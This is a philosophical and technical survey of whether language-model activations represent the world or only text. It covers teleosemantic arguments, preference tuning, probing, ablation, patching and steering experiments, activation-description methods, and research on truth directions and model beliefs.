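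Content that a model acquires from people need not be content that people project onto it. A child may learn about uranium only from a teacher, but her thoughts can be about uranium without the teacher continuing to interpret them. Similarly, a model's activations could owe their content to the people who wrote its training text without anyone interpreting them now.

### What human feedback selects for

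The condition about function is harder to meet because, in training on ordinary text, success means predicting the right token, which is a standard about language. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's proximate function. Its ultimate functions are the broader things it does by predicting tokens, and these may include describing the world accurately.

Their clearest case is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people judge to be better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict people's judgements, and the developers use its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimisation does without the second network. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine applying it with judges who care only about factual accuracy. Say that a judge compares two answers to a question about the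 capital of Australia, and prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". The loss for this pair is

loss = −log σ(β × m), where

m = log[P(better) / P₀(better)] − log[P(worse) / P₀(worse)].

Here P is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this tuning. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which we can set to 1. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model then gives "Canberra" twice its old probability and "Sydney" half, m is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. Gradient descent therefore favours internal states that help the model tell the better answer from the worse. "Canberra" is the better answer because of a fact about Australia, so on this argument the states acquire the function of carrying information about Australia.

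But the formula contains the judge's choice and no term for Australia. If the judge had preferred "Sydney", the same formula would have pushed the model towards that answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that before tuning, a model's features represent how often words occur together (co-occurrence statistics), and that tuning then redirects the features towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of answers.

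Suppose, for example, that the judges are right in 95 comparisons out of 100. A state that tracks the facts helps the model choose the preferred answer 95 times, while one that tracks the judges' beliefs helps it all 100 times. If a state's content is whatever best predicts the reward, then its content is what the judges believe rather than the facts.

A theory of selection need not simply count rewards like this, though. Suppose an experimenter trains a pigeon to peck at triangles by giving it grain whenever she thinks it has pecked at one, and she misreads five cards in a hundred. It would be odd to conclude that the pigeon represents her opinion, because it sees the cards for itself and has no other clue to what she thinks. A language model, by contrast, has only what people have written about Australia, and from the same texts it may also have learned what various kinds of people tend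 to believe. If the judges' mistakes are scattered, tracking each one would probably take a lot of extra machinery, and states that track the facts would do nearly as well. But a state that tracks a popular misconception could do better if all the judges share it.

If every writer and every judge makes the same mistake, nothing in training can separate the fact from the belief, but it doesn't follow that the model's state is about the belief. People who learned from every available book that the sun goes round the Earth had a false belief about the sun, not a true one about the contents of books. If we say that a model trained on those books correctly represents human opinion, we can no longer say that it is mistaken about the sun. This seems to be a drawback of the belief reading, although its defenders could reply that only the people who use the model are mistaken.

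Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory gained its credibility by explaining animals that selection had shaped to feed and flee, whereas a language model's training selects for adequate language, and the model borrows its connection with the world from human raters. Cojocariu is right that the cases differ. A frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" is penalized only if someone notices. Still, if borrowing means only that the connection runs through other people, the difference is in how the model's internal state acquired its function. We would need a further argument to show that a function acquired this way isn't a function to carry information about the world.

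The objection has less force where success depends on the outcome of an action rather than on somebody's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post gives the example of robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the state of the robot's body and records of its movements. On their view, some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a particular outcome in the world. Adding a camera wouldn't be enough to give a model content about the world, since a model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels. Connecting a text model to a robot body wouldn't be enough either if the model only translates instructions for a separate controller. If the argument from feedback works, neither images nor a body is necessary for such content.

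### Prediction without feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for content about the world, particularly in formally constrained domains such as board games. A model that tracks where the pieces are can better predict which moves will be legal, so training to predict moves could select for internal states about the board. Small models trained on game records seem to develop such states.

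It is unclear how far this carries over to cities. The list of moves determines the position of every piece, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the text. Someone who thinks language models represent only text could accept this result without changing her mind. By contrast, a sentence about Paris doesn't determine how many people live there. If a model learns the figure, it does so because people found it out and wrote it down.

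The rival view, that a pretrained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics, also has a difficulty, at least on a simple reading. The statistics of the training text are fixed, but a feature is active on some passages and not on others. The statistics therefore seem to be represented by the weights rather than by an activation. The activation could instead represent that the current passage belongs with others that have a similar vocabulary. That content is still about words, and by Shea's rule about directness it may well be a better candidate than the city.

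### Colour, place and time

Another reply to the octopus argument is to deny that content has to come from causal or informational relations. If structural correspondence can be a source of content, a model might represent colours because its states are related to one another as the colours are. Some evidence for such correspondences dates from 2021, when Abdou and colleagues compared colour words in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colours. According to Williams, they gave the models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and recorded the activations.

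One way to compare the two spaces is to measure how far apart each pair of colours is in the model and in CIELAB. The spaces correspond if pairs that are far apart in one tend to be far apart in the other. Another way is to look for a linear map from the model's points to the colour coordinates. Using two methods of analysis, Abdou and colleagues found modest but statistically significant correspondences.

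In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar with Llama-2 and Pythia models. They used linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to recover where landmarks are and when events took place. Activity along certain dimensions followed the order of events, so a prompt about one event produced a value between those for earlier and later events. Goldstein and Levinstein, whose broader argument comes below, also cite studies of how language models represent colour and direction.

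Williams argues that none of this yet shows that the models represent colours, places or times. Correspondences are easy to find, so some may be coincidences. A model's states may also correspond to one structure only because they correspond to another. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, partly because the colours look alike. A model that learned how people use the words would therefore end up with states arranged like the colours, even if the resemblance to the colours played no further part in its predictions. The correspondence with word use would then explain the model's success more directly than the correspondence with colour.

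Like Shea, Williams therefore requires the model to succeed at a task by exploiting the correspondence. A text-only model's task seems to be producing the right words, so its states presumably need to match the structure of language, and a match with the world looks like a by-product. Williams calls this the challenge of text-boundedness. It affects structural theories as well as informational ones, so switching from an informational theory to a structural one does not by itself answer the octopus argument.

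He thinks that if a model exploits one of these correspondences in a way that explains its success at a task, the correspondence could give its states content about the world, and he considers this a real empirical possibility for models trained on text. Much then depends on what we count as the task. Orléans is about 110 kilometres from Paris and Marseille about 660, but football writers probably mention Paris together with Marseille far more often. An arrangement that puts Marseille close to Paris would help a model continue a match report, but one that follows the geography would be better for saying which city is nearer to Paris. A model could have both arrangements, along different directions, and use each where it helps.

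If researchers found the geographical arrangement, and gradually distorting it made the model's answers about distance steadily worse, this would be evidence that the model uses the arrangement, and it would make coincidence unlikely. A sceptic could still say that "110 kilometres" is the right answer only because it is what people write. But she would then have to treat getting distances right as a matter of matching text, even for two villages that no text has compared. If the model answered such questions correctly, that would favour the geographical explanation, because the actual distances would explain why the answers are right and no earlier comparison in the training text could.

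### Meeting the conditions of several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a more general approach. They collect five conditions from leading theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy each of them:

| Condition | Evidence to which they appeal |
|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes recover facts from activations |
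| States help cause behaviour | Edits to activations change the output |
| Reasoning follows familiar patterns | Work on models' internal "world models" |
| Structure mirrors what the states represent | Studies of colour and direction |
| The information-carrying capacity comes from selection | The training process |

They conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. This approach doesn't require us to settle on a theory first, because if the leading theories all lead to the same conclusion, their disagreements matter less.

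However, the conditions don't distinguish content about the world from content about words very well. A state that represented only the word "Paris" could carry information, affect the output, fit an orderly pattern with states for other words, and owe all of this to training. To tell whether the state represents the city or the word, we need to know which information the model uses and what training selected the state for. Combining evidence from several studies is also risky. If one state carries the information and only a different one has the right structure, neither satisfies a theory that requires both.

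Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge part of this problem. A probe might recover something that the model never uses, so they add evidence from edits to activations. They also leave open what in the world language models represent. In their 2024 preprint, they described models as trained to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear", but in the published version they say instead that later training adds other rewards. The difference matters because tuning may select for states that track what people like if judges reward pleasant answers, whereas there is a better case for content about the world if judges check the answers against the facts. Training could be a form of selection either way, so that conclusion doesn't settle which kind of content the states have.

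### What the model says and what its states represent

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to think that a model could write correctly about Paris without having states about Paris. He thinks it implausible that language models have the kind of content that mental states have, but he holds that their outputs are meaningful. Words belong to an existing public language, and a speaker can use them with their public meaning. On Gareth Evans's account of names, some people keep up the practice of using a name through their acquaintance with the person or thing it names, while others simply pick the name up. Grindrod suggests that a language model could use names as the second group does, even if it could never help keep up the practice.

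*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite view. Many expressions, such as "bank", can mean several things, and the paper argues that only the speaker's intention determines which is meant on a given occasion, and that language models lack such intentions. But this dispute is about what a model's sentences mean. If Grindrod is right, the word "Paris" in a model's answer can refer to the city whether the Paris direction is about the city, the word or nothing. We can't infer what an internal state stands for from the public meaning of the words it helps to produce alone.

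In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a whole language model the way we might treat a scientific model or a city map, and asks what it represents for its users. He answers that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which the model's makers help define by filtering the training text for quality and tuning the model. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction. Even if this is true of the whole model, parts of it could represent other things, much as a novel can contain an accurate street plan of Paris.

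### Facts about models and choices of theory

Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement about text-only training. Experiments could test whether a model uses the arrangement of its place directions to answer questions about distance, and what happens in the model when truth and human opinion differ. To test the second, researchers could tune one copy of a model on the answers of accurate judges and another on the answers of judges who share a known misconception. If the second copy gives the judges' wrong answer but keeps a state that follows the facts, then tuning has changed how the model uses the state but not what the state tracks. If the state now follows the misconception, that would support the claim that tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs.

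Evidence might also show that neither "the city" nor "the word" is a good description of what the Paris direction represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien, because its training history and conditions for success are so unlike ours. The direction might track a grouping of texts that helps with prediction but that we have no word for.

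Other disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about the network. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* and *The Vector Grounding Problem* both accept that a history of selection matters. They could agree on every step of that history and still differ over whether a judge's choice of "Canberra" selects for a state about Australia or for one about the judge's belief. To settle that, we need a rule for choosing among the links of a causal chain, which measurements of the chain don't supply. Similarly, we could know every connection in the octopus's brain, and exactly how its states correlate with coconuts through the castaways' messages, and still have to decide whether that kind of correlation is enough to make the states about coconuts.

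Whether a model's internal states are about the world may matter less than it seems. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can have world-relevant competence without having states directed at the world. If so, a model's good answers don't show that it has such states, and we can't expect poor answers just because a model lacks them.

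## Tests of what a trained network's states carry and how it uses them

Good answers do not show how a system arrived at them. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of Maha, who is driving home along a familiar route when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right out of habit at each junction and been lucky. Coming home without them would not rule out a map either, because the map could be inaccurate or roadworks could have blocked the way.

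In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty colour codes paired with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code got a different name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the figure was 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it was 13%. Memorised pairs can't easily explain the result for the rotated colours. Yetman thinks such results make it implausible that the model is just a look-up table, but he denies that any behaviour is enough to show that a model has a representation. For that, researchers have to examine and alter the internal states.

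### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests of this kind. She divides a network in two at some layer. The upstream system turns an input *s* into an activation h(s), and the downstream system turns h(s) into an output:

*s* → upstream system → h(s) → downstream system → output.

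Harding treats the network's task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A property Z, such as part of speech, has a set of labels, and every input has a true label.

Her main example is BERT, a language model from 2018, after further training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether she is right, we need to know what it would be for BERT's activations to represent parts of speech, and to get one wrong. Harding proposes three criteria:

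- **Information.** The activations carry information about Z.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Here the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, because a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Harding offers the criteria as components that different theories of content can adapt, and she stipulates the task to avoid settling whether text-only models can represent the world.

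### Information: probes and control tasks

To test for information, researchers train a probe. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights and turns the resulting scores into probabilities,

g(h) = softmax(W h).

It learns from activations whose labels the researchers know, and then they test it on new sentences. The connection with information is exact. The mutual information between the label and the activation is

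I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about which is which.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, however, because activations preserve nearly everything about the input, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the part of speech itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a fixed random label, so that "waltzes" might always count as a verb and "carpet" always as an adverb. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90%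 on the random ones, while a small probe scores 95% and 55%. The small probe is better evidence that the activations themselves distinguish nouns from verbs, despite its slightly lower score on the real labels.

Harding explains that this matters for representation because probes stand in for the downstream system, since we don't know how that system decodes the information. If the later layers can't be memorising labels word by word, a probe that does so is a poor stand-in. Similar reasoning favours small probes, and linear ones if later layers mostly read activations linearly. A probe used only to find the layers where some information is easiest to extract needn't resemble the downstream system.

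A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt: if a child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but the child's failure doesn't show that the clues lead nowhere. He and Harding both recommend training several probes. Researchers should also try the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, since random weights can preserve a lot of information too. Even a probe that passes these checks may have learned something that merely correlates with part of speech, such as a word's position in the sentence.

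### Information: labels and descriptions in words

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance. Feature labelling instead starts with a list of the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model can label millions of features this way. But these inputs are a small and unusual sample. If a feature is active on 10,000 passages and the labeller reads the strongest 20, the label "Paris" could be right for those and wrong for most of the other 9,980. The list also omits passages about Paris that don't activate the feature. A stricter check is to predict from the label alone how active the feature will be on new texts, including near misses such as the sentence about Priam's son.

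Newer methods use a language model to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that take a question in ordinary language along with activations that replace some of the input tokens. A researcher might insert three activations from a film review and ask whether the reviewer liked the film. Oracles are trained on questions that the source text answers, and they will respond fluently even when the activation doesn't contain the answer.

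Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for ways to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. Four oracles tried to recover a secret word from models that had learned it in fine-tuning but never wrote it. The oracles' stated confidence was useless for all four. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a better guide. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Used this way, an oracle works rather like a probe, because the possible answers are fixed beforehand.

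Natural language autoencoders do not require known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a version at Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model writes a description of an activation h, and a second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The reward does not require a description to be true, however, and some contained false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

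How much these false details matter depends on what we want to know. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the second model, the one that rebuilds activations, as a judge. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the description of the right activation with descriptions from eight other conversations, and the right one won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then altered one claim in each description so that it asserted something absent from the conversation. Against these altered versions, the originals won only 60.2% of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The study covers a single released autoencoder, and it counts the original descriptions as true when they may contain errors of their own, which would make the comparison less clear. The result still matters for claims about content, because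 deciding whether a state is about Paris or the word "Paris" requires a finer distinction than telling Paris from football.

Zhao, He and colleagues (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, 2026) also found that existing methods of both kinds could give incomplete or invented descriptions. Their method first reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions about the reconstructed text, which a person can inspect. Across six kinds of text, the method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest existing method. Having the reconstructed text makes the readout easier to check, but it doesn't show that the network uses what was recovered, because an activation can preserve a word that no later layer uses.

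### Use: taking information away

Harding's test for use is to take away the information about Z, leave everything else in place, and see whether the output gets worse. Formally, an edit *a* to the activation has to satisfy two conditions. The "ablate" condition is that every plausible and successful probe g for Z becomes less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

According to the "control" condition, the predictions of probes for every other property Y stay almost the same.

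The output must also get worse in the way we would expect. Harding uses a referee's example in which a model, given "the man with the children", assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If an edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also be a worse prediction, but it would suggest that the edit had affected information about tense. For BERT, we would choose sentences that it classifies correctly and whose classification depends on a word being a noun. Removing the information that the word is a noun should lower BERT's confidence in those classifications and leave others unchanged.

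Iterative null space projection is a well-known way to remove information. Researchers train a linear probe for Z and delete from every activation the part that the probe uses. They repeat this with new probes on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. Harding sees two problems with using this method to test whether a network uses Z. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover Z, so the later layers might too, and then an unchanged output would not show that the network doesn't use Z. The more serious problem is that the method has no control condition.

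Deleting one property can also damage another. Suppose activations have two coordinates, a probe for "noun" reads the first, and a probe for "object of the sentence" computes 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second. On the activation (2, 1), the object probe's score is 2.0. Projection deletes the first coordinate, leaving (0, 1), and the object score drops to 0.8. Because objects are usually nouns, a new probe for "noun" can then beat chance by reading the second coordinate, and the procedure deletes that as well. If BERT's verdicts get worse, it may have been using either part of speech or the word's role as object, since the experiment removed both. Harding therefore thinks the method can't separate a hypothesised content from a confounded one, as Williams and colleagues put it. Superposition makes such overlap between properties unavoidable.

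Researchers sometimes compare the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. This controls for the amount of damage, but random directions are unlikely to carry the confounded property. Harding still thinks deleting directions gives coarse evidence about which part of the activation matters.

Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so researchers applying the control condition have to choose properties that appear in some plausible rival explanation. If it is impossible to change the information about Z without also changing the information about Y, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

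### Use: patching, steering and causal abstraction

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part of the activation from another input, instead of deleting it. If the two inputs differ only in Z, and the swap changes the output as changing Z in the input would, then information about Z passes through that part of the network.

Causal abstraction makes such experiments more demanding by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm. Suppose we think a model chooses a verb with two variables, N for the number of the subject and T for the tense. It sets each of them from the text and then looks up the form: singular and past give "was", plural and present give "are", and so on. We also think that a particular direction **w**, of length 1, carries N. Take these inputs:

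- base: "Yesterday the man", where N is singular, T is past, and the verb is "was";
- source: "Today the men", where N is plural, T is present, and the verb is "are".

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base but gives N its value from the source. Plural and past give "were". We then do the same to the network. While it processes the base, we replace the activation's projection onto **w** with the value it has on the source:

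h(base) → h(base) + [**w** · h(source) − **w** · h(base)] **w**.

If we are right about **w**, the network should now also produce "were", which is the correct verb for neither input. The other possible results are informative too:

| Verb after the swap | What the swapped part seems to carry |
|---|---|
| were | number |
| is | tense |
| are | both |
| was | neither, or the network has a back-up copy |

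Researchers repeat this for many pairs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. The pairs need to include irregular plurals such as "men", because a direction that carried only the final *s* would pass if all the subjects were like "boy" and "boys". Researchers also need to limit how activations can be matched to variables, because a flexible enough matching can make the test trivial.

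Harding raises the more basic worry that we must assume the source activation represented "men" correctly before we can conclude from patching that the swap gave the network the value "plural". That assumption seems safe when the model handles the source well, but it is least secure for models that fail on apparently ordinary inputs, where we most want an explanation.

Steering adds a direction to the activation at a chosen strength, h → h + α**v**, without taking a value from another input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 would normally complete with "rabbit". Their autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. At high enough strength, the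 model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan for the rhyme may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been reconstructed imperfectly by the autoencoder.

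Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction this way, since a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary text would. Ablation can miss a direction that the model does normally use, because a back-up mechanism may compensate for its loss. The two methods together give better evidence than either alone, especially if intermediate changes along the direction produce intermediate changes in the output.

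### Misrepresentation: correcting an activation

Determining whether BERT made a mistake about "waltzes" requires a further test. Harding defines a "modify" intervention, which moves the predictions of all successful probes for Z closer to a chosen label while satisfying the control condition. If the chosen label is the true one, the intervention is a "correct" intervention. An activation misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output in an expected way.

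In the example, the true label is "noun". Suppose a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 and "verb" 0.9. Harding measures the distance from the true label by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. After an edit that raises "noun" to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.3 bits. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that supports the researcher's explanation. If BERT still classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, the error may have another cause, such as how BERT handles "danced" with an object. If the activations carried no information about part of speech for any sentence, they couldn't misrepresent it, because they wouldn't represent part of speech.

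Gradient descent can find such an edit by changing the activation and leaving the weights alone. Harding suggests adding a penalty for each property Y that should stay the same:

loss = CE(true label, g_Z(h)) + λ × CE(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h)).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second set of probabilities fits the first badly, and h₀ is the activation before any edit. She uses the penalty to address the problem with null space projection, but it only protects properties that someone has thought of.

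This approach makes some progress on the disjunction problem. Suppose the Paris direction is active on "Paris was the son of Priam, king of", and the model predicts "France". We reduce the activity along that direction, changing the rest as little as we can, and "Troy" becomes the most probable continuation. The later layers were using the activity as a sign of the city. If the direction stands for the city, the improvement makes sense because we removed an error. If it stands for "the city or the prince", its activity was already correct, and it is unclear why removing it should help.

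### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman would leave misrepresentation out of the criteria. On his account, a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour must be robust, as Shea also requires, but need not be successful. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

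He mainly argues that success and failure depend on more than the accuracy of a representation. Someone who always holds a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false, so it would be odd to require every representation to be capable of error.

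The upside-down map shows that failure need not come from misrepresentation. Harding can accept this, because her criterion requires only that error be possible, and an accurate map has no error to correct. It is also doubtful that the case carries over to networks. Conventions among mapmakers and readers settle which way up a map goes, so a reader can misuse it. If a network's later layers respond to high values along a direction as a sign of a verb, we can say they are using it the wrong way round only if something other than their response determines what high values stand for. A theory like Neander's, which bases content on the upstream side, could supply that independent standard, but a theory based mainly on use could not.

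The highway map is a better objection. It plainly misrepresents the side streets, but correcting them wouldn't improve the driver's journey, so by Harding's formal definition it doesn't misrepresent them. Elsewhere she says that processing an input under the wrong label usually, but not always, harms performance, which seems right. It would be better to treat improvement after a correction as evidence of misrepresentation than as its definition. The point about knowledge is less persuasive, because we call a state knowledge only when it is true, and the same kind of state could have been a false belief.

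Leaving out error also makes it hard to say exactly what a state represents. The Paris direction carries information about the city, and about "the city or the Trojan prince". The network can use both, and the direction plays a causal role in behaviour related to both. Yetman's conditions exclude information that isn't used, such as the information a map carries about the ink available at the printer's, but they don't seem to exclude the disjunction. They may be enough to show that a state represents something, but to say what it represents, we need to know which of its occurrences are mistakes.

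Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. If I have a map of Toronto, that should explain how I get between any two places in the city. Likewise, a state that represents part of speech should help explain a network's behaviour wherever part of speech matters. On Harding's approach, we learn only that BERT represents part of speech for judging grammaticality. Explanations that cover many tasks do seem desirable, but researchers can look for them by running her tests on several tasks, and the results may differ between tasks.

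Yetman concedes that robustness depends on the task. A 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, tended to answer yes if the second used only words from the first. By this rule, "The doctor paid the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". The rule works on common test sets but fails on those that researchers designed to expose it, and Yetman accepts that whether the behaviour is robust depends on which test results we are trying to explain. So he and Harding differ less than it first appears, mostly over whether the task belongs in the definition or in the description of the evidence.

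### Truth directions

Several research groups have found that a probe can classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell presented such a probe as a way to extract a model's beliefs, and others hope to detect lies by comparing those beliefs with what the model writes. But the activations might instead represent something closely related to truth, such as what people commonly believe or how likely a sentence is to occur in text.

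| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Common in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | yes | yes | no |
| People use only 10% of their brains. | no | by many | yes |
| (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | yes | few have considered it | no |

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method in 2024. According to Yetman, they trained probes on six sets of statements using the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and accuracy ranged from 72% to 97%. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance, even after they had trained the probes on all the positive versions together with other negated statements. They concluded that the probes had probably found something that only correlates with truth in the training sets. Yetman replies that a probe that reads a correlate still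 shows that there is information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct, but it satisfies only the first of Harding's criteria, and anyone building a lie detector needs to know whether the probe is reading truth or a correlate.

Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with new sets of simple, unambiguous statements, including negations and conjunctions. They probed activations that patching had shown to influence the output, and found linear truth directions that generalised across topics and sentence structures. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark also took steps to show, by intervening on these states, that they affect what the model says. Their work therefore provides evidence that the states carry information about truth and that the model uses it.

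Later research helps to explain why negation caused so much trouble. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Roughly, the part of the activation that depends on truth is then

τ **t**_G + τ*p* **t**_P,

where **t**_G is a general truth direction and **t**_P one whose sign depends on negation. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will read along **t**_G + **t**_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for a true negated statement is |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|². When **t**_P is twice as long as **t**_G, that is 1 − 4 = −3, and the true statement looks false.

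Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, it ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained the larger share in deeper layers.

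Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but the formula suggests something more specific. The product τ*p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the same two statements about Australia. So for these sentences it records whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence claims. This is close to recording whether the two names tend to occur in the same texts.

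The disagreement about negation may therefore come partly from where researchers looked, and perhaps also from differences among models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, hypothesising that generalisation depends more on the model than on the probe, and tested Llama models of several sizes. Poulis and colleagues report that it found strong generalisation across simple logical changes but weaker generalisation to question-answering tests.

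Even a direction that handles negation has limits. For arithmetic, and for statements that require counting through a list of cities, Poulis and colleagues could decode truth only in later layers, and probes for simple facts generalised poorly to tasks with several steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions and could help probes generalise to other factual statements. This partly supports Harding's caution about tasks, because it suggests that a state that tracks truth when a model is checking facts may not do so when the model is only reading.

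Success on negated statements is evidence that the direction does not represent how likely a statement is to appear in text, since few people write that Paris is not in Australia. The direction could still represent common belief, because nearly everyone agrees about where Paris is. Harding's interventions suggest a way to distinguish truth from common belief. Suppose researchers take a model that wrongly says people use only 10% of their brains, and edit its state along the supposed truth direction towards "false". If the direction represents truth, the model should now deny the claim but still answer yes when asked whether many people believe it. If the direction represents common belief, the model's answer about what people believe should change.

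### From representing truth to having beliefs

A state could represent truth without being a belief. As Chalmers points out, the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a desire or a supposition, and these have very different effects on what a system does. In a 2025 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for belief in language models. The state should be accurate about things we would expect the model to know well. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probable. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it as a belief, to decide what to say. They treat these criteria as matters of degree.

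By this standard, the early-layer directions in Llama do badly on coherence, since they give high scores both to "Paris is in France" and to its negation. The later-layer directions do much better, but the gap between their results on simple facts and on arithmetic counts against uniformity. The evidence that the model uses these directions comes mainly from interventions on simple factual statements.

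Context also makes it harder to tell whether a probe is detecting belief. Poulis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could shift a probe's output for that statement. If the premise is good evidence, a believer's judgment should shift in the same way. But if a story opens by placing Paris in Australia, and the state then marks "Paris is in Australia" as true, the state may reflect a supposition made for the story rather than a belief. To find out which, we would have to ask the model a factual question outside the story and see whether the same state still affects the answer.

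## Mathematical theories that predict which distinctions a network learns

Probes and interventions can show that a trained model distinguishes nouns from verbs, or true statements from false ones, but not why training produced those distinctions rather than others. In a growing body of mathematical work, researchers try to derive the reason from the statistics of the training data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this emerging theory "learning mechanics". They want it to make quantitative predictions about training and to include explicit limits on where it applies. They expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability much as physics relates to biology, by explaining why networks form the mechanisms that interpretability describes.

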